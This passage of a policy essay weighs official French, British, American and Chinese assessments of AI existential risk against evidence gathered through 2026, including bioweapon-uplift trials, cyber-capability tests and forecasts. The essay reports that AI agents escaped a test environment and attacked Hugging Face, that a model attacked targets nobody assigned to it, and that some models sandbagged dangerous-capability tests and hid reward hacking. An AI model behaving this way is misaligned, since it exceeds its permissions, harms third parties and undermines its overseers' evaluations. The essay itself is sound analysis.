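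An official who was waiting for evidence, however, would say that the case is unproven and explain what would change his mind, rather than call the warnings a hoax. A concern for demonstrated harm also would not explain why Trump put off the order in May, since nobody had suggested that Mythos had become less capable at hacking.

Disagreement among officials better explains the delay. The security agencies and the Treasury wanted early access to dangerous models, Sacks and his allies wanted fewer obstacles, and Trump listened to whoever had spoken to him most recently. This would mean that the hoax posts and the accord came from different advisers. But there is little reporting on what each official believes, and Trump himself signed both the order and the accord.

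The hoax posts look most like political messaging. Trump wrote them seven weeks before the midterm elections, when voters were angry about data centres and electricity bills, and they focused on conspiracies, Democrats and his own intelligence. Messaging cannot explain the June order, though, because telling the NSA to run a classified test gained him few votes.

The best explanation is probably that officials followed the evidence on hacking, disagreed about how much to ask of companies, and left extinction to a president who treated it as a campaign issue. The orders, the accord and the posts don't assess how likely extinction is. The council's report could be the first American document of this period to examine the control of AI and give reasons, though the council's co-chair has spent more than a year attacking the people who worry about the issue.

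## How the assessments' factual claims compare with the evidence by late 2026

Many official statements about existential risk set priorities or were too vague to check. But the French commission, the House of Lords committee, the organiser of the Paris summit and two of President Trump's advisers also made claims that later evidence can support or undermine. The table covers nine of these claims. In the table, "weakened" means that the evidence makes a claim less likely to be true but doesn't disprove it.

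| Claim | Date | Evidence since | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| French commission: generative AI does not appear to make weapons easier to produce than an online search does | March 2024 | Little benefit to novices in a laboratory trial; expert-level advice from newer models | Weakened |
| French commission: nothing suggests that AI will permanently favour cybercriminals, provided defenders adopt it | March 2024 | Far better attacks in tests, but defenders have the same models | Untested |
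| French commission: AI will in all likelihood not surpass people suddenly | March 2024 | Fast but fairly steady progress overall | Supported so far |
| Lords: almost certainly no existential catastrophe within three years | February 2024 | None, with a few months left | Supported so far |
| Lords: highly likely none within ten years | February 2024 | More than seven years left | Untested |
| Anne Bouverot: no evidence at present that AI might escape human control | February 2025 | AI agents left a test environment and attacked a company | Weakened |
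| David Sacks: the leading companies' models are close together | August 2025 | Still close in September 2026 | Supported |
| David Sacks: models are "still at zero" in setting their own objectives | August 2025 | Agents pursued a subgoal that nobody had given them | Weakened |
| Sriram Krishnan: the notion of imminent AGI is "effectively proven wrong" | August 2025 | No agreed arrival of AGI, but faster progress and some near forecasts | Weakened |

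None of these claims is clearly refuted, partly because most of the officials hedged them.

### Biological weapons

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission wrote that generative AI did not appear to help people make physical, chemical or biological weapons any more than an online search would. Its only source for this claim was a RAND study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), which tested whether language models help people plan an attack.

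They organised 12 teams of three researchers, who played malicious groups such as a doomsday cult. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, while two others also had a language model. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan. Eight experts in biology or security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The overall score was the geometric mean of a plan's biological and operational scores, so good logistics could not make up for unworkable biology.

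Plans by the internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and plans by the teams with a model averaged 3.30, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.64). No plan was good enough for an attacker to use.

The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Calculations from the published figures show that the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. The teams' skills also varied a great deal. Mouton and colleagues added a team of people who were good at getting round chatbots' safeguards, which scored 5.24, the highest of all. But fewer experts scored its plan, and they skipped the discussion that had lowered the other teams' marks. The team's biology score seems to have come from careful reading of academic papers, with little help from the model. Walsh (2024) highlighted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* the finding that a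 team's make-up mattered more than its access to a language model.

One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. The study therefore partly measured how well the safeguards worked, and safeguards are much easier to remove from a model that anyone can download.

The French commission overstated the RAND study's result. The RAND teams planned biological attacks using models from the summer of 2023. They did no laboratory work, so the study could not show whether AI helps people produce a weapon, and it did not cover chemical weapons. Mouton and colleagues also warned that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful. Still, the study was two months old and among the best public evidence available, and the commission hedged its claim with the word "appear". The claim was a fair summary for March 2024, but the commission should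 have said that it might not hold for later models.

A much better test came two years later. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. They gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to teach themselves the skills for building a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. Half could use the internet but not AI tools. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The French commission had made almost exactly this comparison, between generative AI and an online search.

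Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that was not significant. Both groups called YouTube their most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong answers about which DNA fragments to use.

However, so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed. With the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked and learned to grow cells about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, after seeing the data, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible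 range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit, but the data are also compatible with none.

Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do. They supplied the laboratory and materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain, so in that respect the trial was easier than a real attempt. But their participants were beginners, and many used the models badly. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong. Someone with a biology degree might get much more help from the same models, and a beginner might get much more from a 2026 model. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models that new.

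Other evidence is less reassuring. Bengio and colleagues report that one OpenAI model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. They also cite an Anthropic study in which a model without safeguards gave substantial help beyond the internet alone on tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. AI tools trained on biological data can do things that no online search can. Researchers have used one to design a substantially modified virus from scratch, though it infects only bacteria. Only 3 per cent of the 375 biological AI tools in one survey had any safeguards.

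AI companies have also changed how they treat their models. In July 2025 OpenAI classified ChatGPT Agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its safety framework and applied the extra safeguards that classification requires. It did the same for GPT-5 in August. Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, and a Google DeepMind model set off the company's early-warning alert for chemical and biological risk.

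These thresholds are weaker evidence than they sound. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI called its decision precautionary and said it lacked "definitive evidence", and Anthropic said only that it could not rule the danger out. The companies added filters in 2025 because they had found no proof that their models were safe. Those models were much better than the ones available in 2024, when the French commission found no proof of danger and was reassured. The companies were less confident than the commission, but had not shown that it was wrong. Anthropic went further in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, which said that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons.

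The commission's claim has therefore held up fairly well for complete beginners and badly for people who already know some biology. The second group is smaller but more likely to succeed.

### Hackers and defenders

The commission saw "nothing to suggest" that AI would permanently change the balance of power between cybercriminals and defenders, "provided the latter are able to seize these technologies". This condition makes the claim hard to refute, because if criminals gained a lasting advantage, one could always say that defenders had adopted AI too slowly.

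AI systems have become better at cyberattacks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a May 2026 update from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports the length of hacking task that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from autumn 2025, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, including one that would take an expert about 12 hours, so AISI could no longer measure the model's limit.

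AISI also built two simulated company networks for models to attack. Mythos completed a 32-step attack on one network in six attempts out of ten, and GPT-5.5 did so in three. Mythos was also the first model to complete an attack on the other network, succeeding in three attempts out of ten. But the networks were small and undefended, and AISI gave the models a way in. AISI says its results do not show how the models would do against real systems with active defenders.

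According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks cyber attack abilities are increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, a company that makes a model better at programming will usually make it better at hacking too, even without intending to.

In September 2026, *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in the company's safety framework. OpenAI had first treated a model as "High" only seven months earlier. The company was judging its own product, but it also limited the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, at a commercial cost, since those abilities were a selling point.

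In July 2026, AI agents also attacked a real company. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when many of them got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face made it public, OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible.

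Better attacks do not by themselves shift the balance towards attackers, because the same abilities help defenders. A bank can use a model to find holes in its software and repair them before criminals find them. It can also let the model read its source code, which outsiders usually cannot do. If defenders get each new model a few months before criminals do, stronger AI could leave them better off.

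Defenders have disadvantages too. A repair protects only the people who install it, and some hospitals run very old machines. Bengio and colleagues point out that a power company cannot easily adopt an AI tool without good evidence that it is reliable, while a criminal can tolerate one that often fails. Criminals can also download an open-weight model and use it where no company can see what they ask.

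Real-world figures don't yet settle the matter. Bengio and colleagues cite a count in which ransomware attacks on industrial organisations rose by 87 per cent in a year, but they judge that AI contributed little to the rise. Better detection may also explain some increases in reported attacks. Bengio and colleagues' evidence ends before December 2025, so it predates Mythos. The commission's claim about a permanent change remains untested, though it would be hard to write today that there is "nothing to suggest" one.

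### The pace of progress

The French commission expected AI to overtake people gradually. The best evidence for steady progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score. The leading model's score rose without a sudden leap from 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) to 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra), close to the rate of about 14 points a year that Epoch has measured since September 2024.

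Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had grown about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than before. The commission delivered its report in March 2024, so its judgement of the pace of AI predates this acceleration.

The length of programming task that models complete half the time has also grown rapidly, according to METR's estimates. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which uses a revised set of tasks, estimated it at about three and a half hours for GPT-5. METR tested Mythos in March 2026 and estimated at least 16 hours, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. METR had also found an error that inflated its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent, which is small compared with the growth.

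Bengio and colleagues put the average doubling time of these task lengths since 2019 at seven months. AISI calculated 4.2 months, using METR's data since late 2024 and a stricter standard of 80 per cent success. At AISI's rate, task length grows about sevenfold in a year, compared with about threefold at the seven-month rate.

An average can also hide jumps in a particular skill. In AISI's tests, an earlier version of Mythos never completed the second network, but a later version did. Although the index was rising smoothly, officials relying on gradual progress would have had almost no warning of that ability.

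The Lords committee's three-year forecast runs until February 2027. Nothing resembling an existential catastrophe has happened so far, and no known AI accident or attack has come near the committee's much lower threshold for an ordinary catastrophe. The committee deserves only a little credit, because the forecast was easy. Stuart Russell had based his reassurance about the near future on models' inability to carry out long plans. Models have since become much better at long tasks, so his reason is weaker than it was in 2024, and the ten-year forecast has lost some of its support.

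Sacks was right that the race was close. On Artificial Analysis's index of model intelligence, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tied in early September 2026. His conclusion against a rapid take-off is less secure, because AI systems seem to be doing more of the research that could start one. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. These figures deserve some scepticism because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. An independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026), had less favourable results. AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

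Krishnan's claim about AGI depends on what he meant by "imminent". If he meant within a year, he was probably right, since no definition of AGI has won enough agreement for people to say that it has arrived. But he said the idea had been "proven wrong", and forecasters still disagree widely:

- On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's estimate in July 2026 was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a stronger version.
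- The Forecasting Research Institute reported in June 2026 that its median expert expected AGI in 2050 and its median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) in 2047, if it arrives this century at all. Its definition is demanding: an AI must outdo all but the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.
- The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027.
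- Yann LeCun, who sat on the French commission, still says that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

These later dates deserve weight, but the Forecasting Research Institute itself says that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Bengio and colleagues think progress could plausibly slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. An official can still reasonably favor 2047, but the evidence doesn't justify ruling out earlier dates.

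### The 2026 safety report on loss of control

The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, came out in February 2026. France and Britain were among the countries that nominated members of its advisory panel. One of the report's senior advisers, Gaël Varoquaux, had served on the French commission, though advisers did not have to agree with everything in the report.

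Bengio and colleagues agreed with the sceptics on the central point, concluding that current AI systems lack the abilities to cause a loss of control. Agents lost track of long tasks and often could not recover from surprises. Models also could not reliably copy themselves to new computers in the real world, partly because they failed the identity checks required to rent those computers.

They also state that people would lose control of an AI system only if it were capable enough to undermine human control, tended to use that ability harmfully, and had the opportunity to do so, for example through access to cloud computers or permission to spend money. Someone could therefore accept that AI will become extremely capable and still doubt that people will lose control of it, if they expect engineers to make it well behaved or companies to restrict what it can access.

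By the end of 2025 researchers had seen early signs of the first two conditions in laboratories. Some models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after learning that a high score would restrict their use. OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a task was probably a test. Other models had learned to score well by exploiting loopholes, and when researchers penalised this, models could learn to hide it. These experiments were artificial, and the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. The most worrying consequence may be that a company cannot rely on a safety test if the model behaves differently whenever it notices one.

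Experts still disagreed about whether AI could cause human extinction. Some considered it plausible, while others thought that AI would never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues did not try to settle the dispute and gave no probability.

The attack on Hugging Face came five months after they published. It weakens Bouverot's statement in February 2025 that there was no evidence AI might escape human control. Agents had left the environment their makers meant to keep them in, co-operated without permission and attacked a real company. METR found that the agents' actions seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored. OpenAI had given them the test, but nobody had told them to break into another company to investigate the scoring. Sacks had said that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives.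 They may still be close to zero in choosing final goals, but they can evidently choose subgoals that their makers would have forbidden.

The attack was not a loss of control in the full sense, because OpenAI contained the agents once it knew what they were doing. It had also given them a hacking test, so one would expect them to try hacking. A later British experiment suggests the behaviour wasn't a one-off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), AISI tested Astra in a simulation with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its assignment. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent of runs. The more capable model behaved worse, although no real system was at risk and the public uses Astra with the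 safeguards on.

### What bears on extinction

Nobody has tested whether advanced AI would cause human extinction, and nobody could do so safely. Humanity's survival through 2026 is very weak evidence for either side, because nearly everyone on both sides expected it. The available evidence is about the steps that might lead to extinction.

The rapid growth in abilities makes one of these steps, defeating human resistance, more likely. A system that cannot finish a day's work is unlikely to do this, but the best models can now finish some tasks that take a skilled person two working days. The unrequested attacks are somewhat stronger evidence, because many people who were relaxed about powerful AI assumed that it would do only what people told it to.

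The Hong trial is mildly reassuring here too. An AI system that set out to make a pathogen would need laboratories and probably people to do the lab work, and in mid-2025 the best models could not turn many beginners into competent virologists. But the trial offers no reassurance about an AI that could hire or deceive trained biologists, or use robots.

The containment of OpenAI's agents is evidence both for and against the assessments' claims. People regained control within days, and the damage was far from catastrophic. But OpenAI took more than a week to identify the agents, even though they had apparently not tried to survive. A more capable system with a reason to hide might be harder to find.

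The Lords committee heard that there were no agreed warning indicators for catastrophic AI risk. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues still found it difficult to say how likely a model must be to undermine human control before compulsory precautions are justified. Without such a threshold, an official who called the danger hypothetical in 2024 can still call it hypothetical after the events of 2026.

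## Evidence, industrial policy or lobbying: what explains the cases and how much they count

No later event has clearly refuted any of the official claims, so how reassuring they are depends partly on how officials reached them. A committee's conclusion tells us more about AI if the committee examined the evidence carefully than if it would have reached the same view whatever it heard.

### How well each explanation fits

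The table lists facts from each case under the explanation they bear on. The last column gives what outsiders cannot learn from the published record.

| Case | Evidence | Industrial policy | Lobbying | What the record cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House of Lords committee, February 2024 | Questioned Stuart Russell in public and put dates on its forecasts | Feared dependence on foreign firms, but had no budget to defend | Cited Andreessen Horowitz on existential risk as a distraction, but wanted mandatory tests | Why the summary called concerns "exaggerated" when the main text did not |
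| French AI Commission, March 2024 | Cited a good study of biological attacks, but no work arguing that AI could escape control | Asked for €5 billion of public money a year | Mistral's chief executive was a member, but some proposals would have hurt Google and Meta | Who drafted the passages on extinction, and who disagreed |
| French science office, November 2024 | Made no finding about extinction | Compared France's AI strategy with nearly 20 others | No sign of it | Which anxieties the office considered irrational |
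| Paris summit, February 2025 | Organisers gave the new international safety report a marginal place | Macron announced €109 billion of investment | The heads of Mistral and Google spoke there, but nothing published ties them to the agenda | Whether France or the United States kept existential risk out of the statement |
| US orders and action plan, January to July 2025 | Gave no estimate of the risk, though the plan admitted that people poorly understand frontier AI | Made "global AI dominance" national policy | The Commerce Department gave CAISI three jobs that OpenAI had suggested | Whether officials took the idea from OpenAI |
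| Sacks and Krishnan, August 2025 | Pointed to a close race between companies, which has stayed close | Defended a policy that Trump had set in January | Both came from venture capital, and Sacks kept AI investments | Whether they would have thought otherwise without those ties |
| Trump, 2026 | Ordered hacking tests after Mythos, but gave no evidence that the fear of extinction is a hoax | Argued mainly from the lead over China | Reportedly postponed an order after calls from Sacks and technology leaders | What the callers said, and who else advised him |

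Evidence best explains the cases where officials made a narrow claim or took a narrow step. Russell, who is famous for warning about AI, supported the Lords committee's confidence about the next three years. Trump's order on hacking came after a model appeared that was very good at hacking. But nobody in the table produced a study or a worked argument that loss of control is unlikely in the long run. Sacks came closest, but his argument covered only one scenario.

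Industrial policy is a weaker explanation than the table suggests, even though every row has some evidence for it. Nearly every government wants an AI industry, so a search would find economic motives even if officials had formed their views in some other way.

The American change of January 2025 is the closest of these cases to an experiment, because the policy changed as soon as the president did. American companies led the world before and after Trump took office, and researchers had learned nothing that week that made AI look safer. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong new model, R1, on the day of the inauguration, but Trump's party had promised six months earlier to revoke Biden's order. Party politics therefore explains the timing better than evidence, industrial policy or lobbying does, although the new president also brought different investors into the White House.

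### Britain in 2023 and China in 2025

Britain's example in 2023 suggests that wanting an AI industry is not enough to make a government play down loss of control. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, told the Royal Society on 26 October that he was "unashamedly optimistic" about technology and that the speech he really wanted to give was about AI's opportunities (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). But he also said that humanity could lose control of AI completely "in the most unlikely but extreme cases", and he repeated the scientists' statement about extinction. LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* also quotes him as saying that people need not lose sleep over the risk yet.

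His government published a discussion paper, *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, to go with the speech. The paper described two ways in which people might lose control. They might hand over more and more decisions until it became very hard to take them back, or AI systems might actively seek influence. It reported that many experts thought this very unlikely, and that many others feared a loss that could be "permanent and catastrophic".

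The British drafters and the French commission described the evidence in much the same way. The British drafters called a catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk", in a passage quoted in the forum post *UK Government publishes “Frontier AI: capabilities and risks” Discussion Paper*. Less than five months later, the French commission called existential threats "still hypothetical". Yet the British hosts gave loss of control its own session at Bletchley Park, according to the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023), while the French hosts left it off their agenda in Paris. The state of the evidence therefore cannot explain that difference.

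Britain is an imperfect counterexample, because safety was part of its industrial plan. It had no company the size of Google, but it could hope to become the place where other countries' companies brought their models for testing.

The industrial-policy explanation fits China less well. In August 2025 its government launched a drive to spread AI throughout society, according to *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance from CAICT, a state research institute. A month later the country's main cybersecurity standards committee released its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, quotes the framework's warning that sudden leaps in intelligence cannot be ruled out, after which AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, "creating risks of vying with humanity for control". This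 is more explicit about AI seeking power than any text in the table, and China's experts wrote it while the country was trying to catch up with the United States.

The committee had already written something very similar a year earlier. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) quotes the first version of the framework on AI that might reproduce itself and compete with people. The new version has more on remedies. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the drafters wanted people to keep the final say at critical stages, and suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Alibaba and Huawei took part in the work, so a framework can address loss of control even when national champions are involved.

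There are several reasons not to read too much into this. The framework is not binding and covers nearly thirty risks. Sheehan and Singer write that China's binding AI rules have mainly concerned political content, and that Beijing still gives development more weight than risk. They also point out that AI outside human control would be outside the Communist Party's control too, so the party has its own reason to dislike the idea. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established Chinese definition of loss of control over AI, and its own definition includes machines that fail to work as people intended. That ambiguity matters little for the passage Jiang quotes, which is plainly about AI that seeks power.

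The framework could also have a diplomatic purpose. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes multilateral co-operation as one of the framework's aims. But Sheehan and Singer think the main audience was Chinese, partly because the committee released the text during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations meetings a week later.

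In both countries officials named the risk but avoided binding rules about it. France did much the same in November 2023, when it accepted the Bletchley text on catastrophic harm but opposed binding rules for large models. A government that wants an AI industry can talk about loss of control without doing its companies much harm. Industrial policy therefore explains the resistance to rules fairly well, but it explains the silence about the risk in Paris and Washington less well. The hosts in Paris had a more specific motive than wanting an industry, since they were trying to attract investors and calm a nervous public. In Washington there was the dispute over what "safety" meant.

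### What evidence of lobbying would look like

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition of regulatory capture as the process through which "special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". The article lists three conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, companies that know much more than officials do, and concentrated resources. AI policy meets all three. Officials who realise how little they know consult experts, who often work for the companies.

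Dal Bó's definition is very broad, because a company also affects state intervention when it persuades a minister with a sound argument. The more interesting claim is that an official text came out differently because a company wanted it to, regardless of the merits, but this is difficult to show.

Political scientists address part of the problem by comparing government texts before and after outside groups request changes. *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason and Susan Yackee, cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), compared American federal rules before and after public consultation, using almost 1,700 comments. The agencies tended to change their rules in the direction businesses had asked for, but did not do the same for other commenters. With a draft, a dated request and a final text, researchers can at least see whether the text changed and whose position it moved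 towards.

Few of these cases are fully documented. The White House invited comments on its action plan but published no draft to compare with the final version. The French commission published neither drafts nor minutes. The best evidence concerns Trump's order of June 2026, whose signed version gave the government a shorter period of early access to models than the draft had. We would expect successful lobbying to produce such a change, but it affected only a detail of a voluntary scheme and is little evidence of whether anyone believed AI could cause extinction.

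Companies can also have influence without asking for anything in writing. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts. Experts in 15 of the interviews described companies shaping which subjects policymakers discuss, 13 described direct advocacy, and seven described influence through status. The interviews record what experts believe happens and don't prove that it happened in any given case. Still, their answers fit the French commission well, since LeCun was a famous scientist who sat on it and did not need to lobby anyone.

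The fullest new evidence about the French Artificial Intelligence Commission comes from one of its members, Cédric O, who testified under oath in May 2026 to a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence. According to the official record, Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023, through his consulting company, and advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024. The commission formed its views between September 2023 and February 2024, so he was Mistral's public-affairs adviser for practically the whole time he was helping the commission decide what to tell the government.

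He told the inquiry that his positions had not changed "one iota" between government and business, and offered to send quotations to prove it. If that is right, he already agreed with Mistral when he became its adviser, and the job did not make him a sceptic. But he left government in May 2022, and by his own account the rules he objected to only appeared in September 2023, so his earlier statements could show little more than a general dislike of cautious regulation.

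He thought those rules came about because the European Commission "woke up" after what he called Elon Musk's letter on the systemic risks of AI, apparently the pause letter, and decided that it urgently had to regulate large models. On this account, alarm about advanced AI led directly to the rules Mistral was fighting, which would have given its adviser a reason to want less alarm. However, he said such rules were a problem only for smaller companies, not for one that had raised as much money as Mistral. He also favoured strict duties for AI aimed at children, although they would burden his new company.

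His argument about the law resembles the one in the commission's report. He wanted the law to govern uses of the technology, not the technology itself, and borrowed a comparison that he said Luc Julia, another member of the commission, often makes. Nobody regulates hammers, but the law forbids hitting people with them. The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, replied that a hammer does not decide where to strike. She was thinking of the algorithms that choose what people see online, but her reply also applies well to AI agents. Julia, who worked for Renault and had no known tie to Mistral, seems to have liked the same argument, which makes it a little less likely that the report got it from Mistral.

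### How far a sceptical assessment should lower an estimate

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk is serious, meaning that advanced AI would probably cause an existential catastrophe without strong precautions. An official body then publishes a sceptical report. They should lower their estimate according to how much more likely the report was if the risk is not serious than if it is.

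The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a report counts as evidence about the risk. It is the probability that a government would publish the report if the risk were serious, divided by the probability that it would if the risk were not. A ratio of 1 means the report should not change anyone's mind. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more reassuring the report is.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the risk is serious in 100 of 1,000 situations like ours. The first body wants an AI industry and would write a sceptical report in 80 per cent of the serious situations (80) and 90 per cent of the others (810). The risk is therefore serious in 80 of the 890 situations with a sceptical report, so a reader who sees one lowers their estimate from 10 per cent to about 9.

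The second body's report could match the first's word for word, but this body investigates well and reports what it finds. It would be sceptical with probability 0.2 if the risk were serious and 0.8 if it were not. It therefore writes 20 sceptical reports in the 100 situations where the risk is serious and 720 in the 900 where it is not, so the risk is serious in about 2.7 per cent of the cases where it writes a sceptical report (20 out of 740).

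| What the reader sees (invented numbers) | Probability if the risk is serious | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scepticism from a body that leans that way | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 9.0% |
| Scepticism from a body that investigates well | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 2.7% |
| The claim that today's AI will not end humanity | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9.9% |
| A summit agenda without loss of control | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 9.5% |

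The French commission's claim about today's AI is almost no evidence for or against existential risk (its likelihood ratio is near 1), because it was true whether or not later systems would be dangerous. People who feared later systems accepted it too.

An agenda is slightly stronger evidence, but still weak. Macron would have wanted to announce €109 billion of investment whether or not advanced AI was dangerous, and his guests would have come to hear about it. The likelihood ratio is slightly below 1 because the organisers might have had to put the danger on the programme if the evidence for it had been very strong.

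The commission also judged that existential threats are hypothetical and should not dominate policy. On this point, it resembles the first invented body more than the second. The state had already earmarked almost €2.5 billion of its France 2030 investment plan for AI, according to the Autorité de la concurrence, France's competition regulator. *Introduction to French AI Policy*, a forum post, describes two commission members, LeCun and Mensch, as notable sceptics about catastrophic risks. A government that appoints such people to find a way for France to lead in AI will probably get a report that plays down the risk of extinction, however large that risk is.

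The Lords committee deserves more weight because it had no programme to promote, published its evidence and questioned someone who disagreed with its conclusion. If one guesses that it would have called the concerns exaggerated with probability 0.6 if the risk were serious and 0.8 if it were not, a 10 per cent estimate that the risk is serious falls to about 7.7 per cent. The 0.6 is high because the committee considered only language models and the next three years, so it could easily have missed a danger from later systems.

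Readers who have studied the same evidence should lower their estimates by less, because the committee's verdict is useful mainly as a summary of testimony and papers that most people will never read. Someone who has already taken Russell's testimony into account would partly be counting it twice by also adjusting for the verdict.

### Bodies that follow one another

Independent reports can change an estimate a lot because their likelihood ratios multiply. If five sceptical bodies reported independently, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.5 (an invented figure), their reports would together lower an estimate of the risk from 10 per cent to about 0.35 per cent. But if four of them only repeated the first, the five reports should count as one, and the estimate should fall only to about 5.3 per cent.

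The French bodies did not work independently. Anne Bouverot co-chaired the commission and then organised the summit. Martin Tisné sat on the commission and led one of the summit's tracks. The science office heard the commission's co-chairs while preparing its own report. The American documents and posts all come from one administration, whose members would be expected to agree.

The Lords committee reported before all of them and shared no members with them. It cited Andreessen Horowitz, Krishnan's former firm, but also heard from dozens of other witnesses. The seven rows in the first table reflect perhaps three independent judgements: one British, one French and one American. The American one is the least informative because most of the documents behind it do not discuss how likely a catastrophe is.

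### The case for taking the scepticism seriously

All this may be too hard on the officials, who heard the warnings from some of the people best qualified to give them. Russell testified to the Lords, Bengio went to Paris, and the French commission held hearings with 600 experts and stakeholders. Most officials still did not make extinction risk a priority. If the argument for existential risk were as strong as its supporters think, it should have persuaded more of the intelligent outsiders who had time to listen.

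Outsiders also have an advantage over specialists. Most people who spend their careers on AI catastrophe chose the subject because it already worried them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Politicians did not enter their field for this reason. They also hear from experts in many fields who each think the government is neglecting a serious danger, so they get some practice at discounting such warnings.

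It is also not obvious that AI experts know much about the AI of 2040. On the day of Sunak's speech, the engineer Lionel Tarassenko warned in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023) that extrapolation is "a very inexact process", with results often no better than random.

Self-interest also gives ministers reasons to take extinction risk seriously, because extinction would kill their children and end their country's AI industry. A minister who privately believed there was a one in ten chance of everyone dying would be unlikely to keep quiet to secure a few data centres. Governments may also know things that the public does not. One of the documents Britain published in October 2023 drew on intelligence assessments, according to the UK Government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*.

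These are good reasons not to dismiss the officials, but they have limits. The point about ministers' children applies only to those who have formed a belief about extinction, and probably most never have. People rarely investigate a possibility that would be inconvenient if true and that nobody around them takes seriously. None of the bodies claimed to have secret evidence that AI is safe. And if long-range forecasts are no better than random, as Tarassenko warned, the Lords committee was not justified in calling a decade without catastrophe "highly likely".

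The strongest argument for giving these assessments weight is that outsiders were not persuaded of the risk, but it holds only if they understood what they rejected. The Lords committee mostly did. The French commission may not have, since it cited the wrong letter.

### The interests behind alarmed assessments

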